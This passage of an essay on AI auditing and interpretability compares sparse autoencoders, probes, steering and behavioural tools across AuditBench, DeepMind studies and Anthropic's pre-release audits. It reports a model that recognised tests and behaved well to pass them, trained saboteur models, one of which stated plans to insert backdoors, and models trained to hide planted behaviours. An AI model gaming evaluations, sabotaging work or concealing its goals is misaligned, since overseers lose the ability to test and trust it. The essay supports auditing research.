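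*AuditBench* doesn't penalize false alarms, because every model had a planted behaviour and only the best of an agent's ten guesses counted. It also doesn't show how well an agent would do with the whole set of tools, because it tested each tool separately, alongside chat.

### Could SAEs be the decisive method?

*AuditBench* offers only limited support for the idea that SAEs could make most other methods unnecessary. SAEs have been the leading candidate for this because, if one could list every concept a model was using, an auditor could look for the suspicious ones. In the study, SAEs provided little benefit overall, though they did help with one model that was biased against AI regulation. The agent identified this bias in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with an SAE, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with scaffolded text completion, which needs no access to the model's internals.

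In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more direct test. They wanted to detect users' harmful intentions, including in requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They expected an SAE to do well because a detector based on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

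An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations was almost perfect, even on new jailbreaks. A detector based on a single SAE feature couldn't fit its training data. A detector that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. These probes did worse on the new jailbreaks too, so the SAE seems to discard some of the relevant information. That is a serious weakness for an auditing tool, because an auditor doesn't know in advance which information will matter.

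The SAE also helped the researchers notice that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They corrected this before comparing the methods. They think they could probably have found the problem without an SAE, given more time.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* comes closer to testing whether SAEs add anything to a set of other tools. SAE-based detectors occasionally beat standard methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a combination of standard methods didn't consistently improve results. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers say that promising early results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline for comparison.

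### SAEs against random directions

The usual measures of SAE quality may also be too easy to satisfy. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) first tested four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space. Some features appeared much more often than others, as in real models. All four types reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

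A TopK SAE allows only a fixed number of features to be active at a time. When every feature was equally common, it recovered 99.9% of them, while the other types of SAE recovered almost none. So the failure isn't inherent in SAEs, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features.

The researchers then trained SAEs on real language models, but kept some of the SAEs' components at or near random values. If a high score requires learning the model's features, these restricted SAEs should have scored much lower.

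| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability, as judged by a language model | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

It would be easy to conclude that SAEs are no better than chance, but the restriction behind the best reconstruction and editing scores was fairly loose. Each feature's direction d had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction r. That still allows

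d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Training can choose u freely, so a feature could reach a similarity of about 0.6 with something the model really represents. In Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The restricted SAE therefore had considerable room to learn.

When the directions were completely fixed, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and editing to about 0.6, but in one comparison the score for predicting a concept still matched a fully trained SAE's. With tens of thousands of random directions to choose from, some will happen to fit a given concept.

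Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of the method itself. That seems right, because an auditor can still use a feature's label as a suggestion and test it by talking to the model. Despite their negative results, Smith and colleagues expect SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour, and cite the auditing game as an example.

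### Choosing the tool by the task

At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now starts with a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then picks a task on current models that measures progress towards it. For example, the goal might be to stop models behaving differently when someone is testing them, and the task might be to suppress that behaviour in a model that already shows it.

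The team tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering, and develops more complicated ones only if these fail. It considers SAEs good for discovering things nobody was looking for, but prefers to build a dataset when it already knows what to study.

This is compatible with Casper's toolbox, which he also wants to limit to tools proven on useful tasks. Google DeepMind's condition is stricter, because a complicated tool must also outperform simpler ones.

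Critics object that the approach rules out the research most likely to produce a breakthrough. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argues that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would be useful, and that researchers who demand results within ten years may never try anything comparable. Another replies that the great majority of progress comes from modest improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that interpretability research takes on the work of studying a model's internals but competes on the same measures as methods that don't, so the methods that survive are the ones that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The post recommends that researchers commit fully either to understanding models or to scoring well.

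The objection has some force, because a task can be a poor guide to the final goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions, which would do well on a carelessly designed benchmark but fail against strategic deception. But the same team spent much of 2024 improving SAEs' reconstruction scores without such tasks, and says it learned far more about SAEs' value from trying to use them.

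### Audits before a model's release

The team's main example comes from Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in behavioural tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass.

Anthropic's interpretability researchers then steered the model away from recognising tests by finding a direction related to this awareness and subtracting it from the activations. When they ran the tests again, the rate of misaligned behaviour was now about 8%. More tests of the same kind would probably not have revealed this, because the model could have recognised them too. The researchers used an internal tool to correct the result of a behavioural one on a model that the company was about to release.

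This simple method derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not outperform it. Nanda (2025) uses the case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for testing methods on concrete safety tasks.

The 8% figure is less certain than it looks, because steering can change more than one thing. Google DeepMind notes that it is hard to verify whether the model's awareness of the test had been hiding a behaviour or the intervention caused it. The false confessions in *AuditBench* show that this risk is real. To check, an auditor could steer the model equally strongly in unrelated directions and see whether misaligned behaviour also increases.

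Anthropic has tested a version of its audit that uses only behavioural tools. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) examined whether the audit could detect a model that was sabotaging the company's work. They trained three saboteurs and added two harmless models for comparison, so the auditing game could reveal false alarms, unlike *AuditBench*.

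Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts in all. A researcher who also works on Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the five models. He classified all of them correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

The automated report caught only one of the three. Summaries of individual conversations had almost always flagged sabotage correctly, but the evidence disappeared when the system combined the summaries. If 10 of 400 transcripts score 9 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is 2.18, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary 2. The researcher succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself.

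He still missed something that a different tool could have found. When asked to continue the phrase "The next time I'm deployed," outside the role of an assistant, one saboteur wrote that it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. The same kind of indirect prompt had worked in the original auditing game. Treutlein and colleagues warn that they hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide, so the result is weak evidence about a model that tries to avoid detection.

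All the tools in these audits were post hoc. The auditors studied models that developers had trained in the usual way. A likely reason is that Google DeepMind sees no sign of inherently interpretable models becoming cheap enough for the most capable systems. Casper proposed combining intrinsic and post hoc tools, so the intrinsic half of that proposal remains untested in the setting where it would matter most.

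### The case for concentrating on one approach

A developer with limited time could reasonably conclude from these results that it should perfect one good method. In *AuditBench*, scaffolding improved text completion by about 23 points, and none of the tools that read internals brought a comparable gain. Making their output usable also took a lot of work. For example, the SAEs and activation oracles needed several stages of filtering before an agent could make sense of their output. Every additional tool takes time away from improving the best one and may also distract the investigator.

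This is a good argument against adding tools indiscriminately, but it doesn't identify a method that a developer could safely rely on alone. Scaffolded text completion led because it succeeded more than 80% of the time on the document-trained models. Its overall average was 58%, so it must have succeeded only about 31% of the time on the models trained with conversations. It probably did well on the document-trained models because they had learned the behaviour from plain text, and text completion gets them to produce more text like that. A real model's unwanted goals might not come from documents describing them.

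Other methods were better for some behaviours. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Chatting with the model rarely exposed this, and none of the tools that read its internals helped, but scaffolded user persona sampling revealed it in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour. The model wrote messages as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent the idea of comparing how the model treated people from different companies. With Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, an internal tool exposed what behavioural tests had missed.

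The evidence therefore favours developing a few tools well and choosing ones likely to fail for different reasons. Running them in separate audits should also reduce the risk that one tool's false leads affect the results from the others. This may still not be enough for models that conceal their behaviour well. On the conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment training, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.
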